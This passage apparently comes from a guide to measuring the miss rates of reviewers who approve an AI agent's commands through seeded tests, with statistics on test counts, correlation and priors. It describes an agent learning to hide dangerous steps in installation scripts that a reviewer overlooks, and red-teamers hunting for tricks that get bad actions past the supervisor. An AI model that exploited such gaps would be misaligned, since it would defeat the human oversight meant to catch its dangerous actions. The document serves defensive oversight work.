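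A developer who can't trust published rates can measure the supervisors' error rate with seeded tests. For a person approving commands, the software could occasionally swap the text of a prompt to show a dangerous command, as in Anthropic's experiment, and make sure the command never runs.

More tests let a developer estimate a reviewer's miss rate more precisely. The table gives 95% intervals for a reviewer who misses one test in ten, and an upper limit for one who misses none.

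| Seeded tests | True miss rate if the reviewer misses 10% | Upper limit if the reviewer misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% to 26% | 10% |
| 100 | 6% to 17% | 3% |
| 300 | 7% to 14% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 9% to 11% | 0.1% |

The last column follows a simple rule. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

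upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

A reviewer who catches the danger in all 30 tests may still miss one danger in ten. It takes about 3,000 tests without a miss to show that a reviewer misses fewer than one in 1,000, which would be an ordinary level of reliability for a simple action in a nuclear plant.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Suppose ten reviewers take 30 tests each, and the correlation between two answers from the same reviewer is 0.1. Statisticians would divide 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the tests provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Giving a few tests to each of many reviewers is usually better than giving many tests to a few reviewers.

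Frequent tests can also distort the error rate they measure. If one real command in 1,000 is dangerous and one command in 20 is a seeded test, the reviewer sees dangerous commands about 50 times as often as in untested work and will probably catch more of them. The reviewer's real work benefits too if the tests continue permanently. If they stop after a month, the measured error rate will be too low for the work that follows.

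Keeping the tests as rare as the real dangers avoids this but takes a long time. At one test per 1,000 commands, 300 tests require 300,000 commands. Thirty reviewers each handling 100 commands a day would need 100 working days, by which time the developer might have replaced the agent. A practical compromise is to run frequent tests for most reviewers and rare ones for a comparison group, then compare the two groups' miss rates.

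Seeded tests measure error rates only for clear cases, where people agree on the answer. A project can test whether reviewers catch a planted command that wipes a live database, but it can't count disagreement as error when the offensiveness of a planted joke is a matter of opinion.

A published rate can still serve as a starting guess. Suppose a developer begins with HEART's error rate of 0.11 and gives it as much weight as ten tests. If reviewers then miss 12 of 20 seeded tests, the combined estimate is (1.1 + 12) ÷ (10 + 20), or 44%. If they miss 120 of 200, the estimate is 58%, close to the observed 60%. After a few hundred tests, the choice between HEART and THERP has little effect on the estimate.

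### A good average with one bad gap

An accurate average miss rate can be a poor guide to safety when a policy learns from its supervisors. Suppose a reviewer misses every dangerous command hidden inside an installation script and catches all others. If 0.5% of the dangerous commands in the tests are hidden this way, the reviewer's true miss rate on the tests is 0.5%. The chance that 300 tests include no such command is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. In that case the reviewer gets a perfect score, and the developer correctly concludes that the average miss rate is probably below 1%.

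The conclusion holds only for that mix of commands. If the agent learns to put its dangerous steps in installation scripts, the reviewer will miss all of them and the 3/*n* limit will no longer apply.

A developer can reduce this risk by counting each kind of danger separately. With ten kinds, 30 tests of each would put an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate for any one kind. To have 95% confidence in all ten limits at once, the developer would need about 50 tests of each kind, or 500 in total. This method covers only the kinds of danger that somebody has thought of.

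To find other errors, people or another AI can deliberately try to get bad actions past the supervisor. Their success rate does not estimate how often the supervisor errs in ordinary work, since they are looking for the worst cases. But one trick that works reliably may matter more than the average error rate, because a policy in training could find it too. The developer should repeat the search with each new version of the agent and add any real failures that the supervisors missed to the next round of tests.
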